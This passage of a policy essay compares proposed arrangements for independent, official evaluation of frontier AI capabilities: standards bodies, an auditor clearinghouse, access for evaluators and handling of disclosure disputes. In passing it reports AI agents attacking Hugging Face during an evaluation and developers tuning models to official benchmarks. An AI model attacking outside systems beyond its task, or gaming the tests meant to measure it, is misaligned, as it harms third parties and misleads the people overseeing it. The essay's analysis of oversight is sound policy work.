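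A single standards body would be safer than the rating agencies because it would remove that choice, but the companies could still threaten its budget. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want three separate funds. AI companies would not pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", but they would pay for shared testing software, perhaps through MLCommons. Public-interest institutions such as the research organisation RAND would run the evaluations. Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

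These conditions are sound, but they leave two problems. Somebody other than industry must pay for the specifications, and neither Congress nor a philanthropist with known views about AI is obviously neutral. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend certifying a developer's processes instead of individual scores, because models change quickly. That suits a safety certificate, but a statistic is meant to describe a particular point in time, and the monthly unemployment rate is useful because BLS measures it the same way again the next month.

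Others object to the voluntary start. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on aviation regulation, that could block a model from the agency's first day. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that foreign companies have little reason to accept an American body's verdict except to keep selling in the United States.

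Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). At the end of September, six companies instead signed a voluntary White House document promising to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The document did not settle who would choose the auditor or evaluator.

### The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse

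In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh complain that AI safety claims rest on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies pick. They want a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and decide which auditor examines which developer.

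An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for neutral assignment. Plants there used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to test a different system at several hundred plants. For about half of the plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and engineers rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

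The experiment changed payment, assignment and rechecking at the same time, so its results can't be attributed to random assignment alone. It suggests that a clearinghouse should recheck some results, which fits the case for a separate checker. A second precedent is less encouraging. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board to assign credit-rating agencies to issuers of complex securities, but the final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never set one up.

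Assigning auditors has a drawback for a capability series that it lacks for pollution, where every auditor measures the same smoke in the same way. If one auditor tests this year's model and another tests next year's, the score may change because the auditor did. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores show how big that effect can be. Auditors would need a common harness, and whenever the auditor changes, the old and new auditors should both test at least one model.

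Garcia and Siegel Singh chose private auditors partly because they doubt that federal agencies can stay independent. They cite recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, on the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, and a president who wanted a favorable result could put pressure on whoever assigns the auditors. A developer could also decline to opt in. Illinois has partly addressed that problem. From January 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But those audits check whether companies comply with the law, and the companies themselves will commission them.

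### Why access is not evidence

Other people in the field put more weight on access than on who pays. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the finished model, shortly before release, come too late. Apollo, a testing company, wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It would benefit from this, since it is trying to become one of these evaluators, but an incident in July supports its point about timing. OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation, while the model involved was still in development.

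*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) takes up the next difficulty, which is how to make sure the results are useful once companies have let outsiders in. METR's work at Anthropic illustrates the difference between access and evidence. The redactions left the public with a conclusion, a range and a list of what was missing, so the public got much less evidence from that access than METR did.

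Access also may not give evaluators the evidence they need, even if they have an office at OpenAI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results about anything beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel of Stanford called the situation "a mess", telling NPR that each step from a single model to a system and then to several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

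Evidence is also expensive to collect and hard to read. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) reports that testing some agents on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars per agent. Agents also produce more records than people can read, so the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used other agents to search the records. They acknowledged that this method had its own limits and biases.

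This is a reason to settle definitions and publication rights before the evaluators arrive, not to reduce their access. If METR and Anthropic had agreed in advance which numbers would be published regardless of the results, readers would have more of the evidence now. Developers will seldom agree to that voluntarily, so access by invitation is a poor basis for an official series.

### One official series or several

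One argument for a single series is that readers compare a new score with the last one without knowing that developers produced them under different conditions. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post by the writer of OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, makes this complaint. Anthropic changed its method for SWE-bench Verified in nearly every release from Claude 3.7 onward, and ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only 489 of the 500 problems. The writer comes from a competitor, but OpenAI's own o3 score on FrontierMath had the same weakness. Having many series also lets each side of an argument quote the one it prefers.

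A single official figure would end some of that, but developers would also target it. They already train on tasks like METR's, and they would have much more reason to do so if a law or a share price depended on one index. A second series, made by different people from different tasks, would reveal the distortion, as the household survey did for police crime figures. Private measures also matter when an official one goes wrong, and in Argentina they were the only way to see that it had.

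Official statistics don't rely on a single series either. The Federal Reserve's inflation target refers to one price index, while Social Security payments follow another, published by a different agency. BLS reports employment from both a payroll survey and a household survey. Still, statistical offices name one headline measure for each concept. People may argue about which survey is the better guide in a given month, but it is clear which one provides the official unemployment rate.

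The same arrangement would work well for AI, with one official definition and headline figure for each capability, at least two organisations running tests, and others free to publish rival series. The extra testing would cost little compared with what developers spend on training. The larger danger is that the official series would drive out the others, as happened to the trade associations' estimates of oil and gas reserves. Losing those estimates did little harm because the associations had a stake in the answer, but losing METR or Epoch would do more. A law that created an official series should therefore give accredited outsiders the same access to models as the official tester.

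### A dispute before a share listing

Suppose a developer is about to sell shares to the public. It states in its prospectus that its best model has a time horizon of 20 hours, but an outside evaluator is about to publish an estimate of nine hours. The developer objects that the evaluator's harness discards the model's earlier reasoning. It might be right, as OpenAI was about ARC Prize's harness, but it might also be trying to delay bad news until it has sold the shares.

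Under today's informal system, the developer can delay the report by using its right to review confidential material. The evaluator may be able to disclose that it was blocked, if it reserved that right beforehand, as METR did with Anthropic. Investors would see only the 20-hour figure.

Hassabis's standards body would do better in one respect, because the SEC would both supervise it and review the prospectus. SEC staff could ask the company to explain the difference between the two figures, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But the developer would be funding the body, and the developer's rivals might sit on the board and have their own reasons to prefer the lower number. If the figure stayed unpublished during an appeal, any developer with a bad score would have a reason to appeal.

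A clearinghouse would keep a developer from finding a friendlier auditor, but members that had opted in could still leave unless membership required the multi-year commitment that Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

An EIA-style agency could publish the nine-hour result on the announced date, print the developer's objection beside it, and rerun the test with the disputed setting in time for the scheduled revision. A separate regulator like OSR would then check whether the agency had followed its own rules. This arrangement is the fairest to investors, though a company whose objection was right might suffer weeks of bad publicity. The agency can reduce that risk by agreeing on the harness with the developer before anyone runs the test, when neither knows which choice will give the higher score.

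### A request to hold a result back

The second case is harder. An evaluator finds that a new model can break into the control systems of a widely used type of water pump. The government asks the evaluator to publish nothing until the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

A delay is reasonable here, and any evaluator would probably agree to one. But the request could grow to cover the whole result or become permanent. At UK AISI or its American counterpart, a minister or secretary could order this. A standards body working with national laboratories would depend on them for classified information and would have little reason to resist. Auditors in a clearinghouse who protested might worry about their next assignment.

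Even a statute like EIA's, which lets the agency publish without other officials' approval, doesn't let it publish classified information, and the executive branch decides what to classify. Marcus (2026) complains in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government already uses a framework that almost nobody has seen to judge which frontier models companies may release. A lawsuit by Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records, which by his account revealed very little. Marcus often criticizes the industry, but the government could answer his complaint by publishing the framework.

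Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body set three tiers of disclosure before it has any findings to withhold: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details. For the water pump, the public would learn that the model had reached, say, level 4 for hacking, the manufacturer would learn about the flaw, and only cleared officials would see the method. The tiers have to apply to every model, because if an agency withheld details only when the result was alarming, readers could infer the result from the omission.

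A public rating might still help thieves identify which model is worth stealing. But developers often reveal this themselves, as Anthropic did in spring 2026 when it held back its Mythos model because of the cybersecurity risk. A rating would add little to such an announcement, and would help thieves more when the developer had said nothing.

The law could also require a named official to sign each request for delay and give it an expiry date, and it could let a regulator with security clearance examine the full result. These safeguards might not work, since the Pentagon moved its weapons-testing reports behind a login despite a legal duty to publish them. A foreign tester would offer some protection because the US government can't classify what UK AISI finds with its own tests. But the two governments share intelligence, and Britain would probably listen to a US request to withhold the findings.
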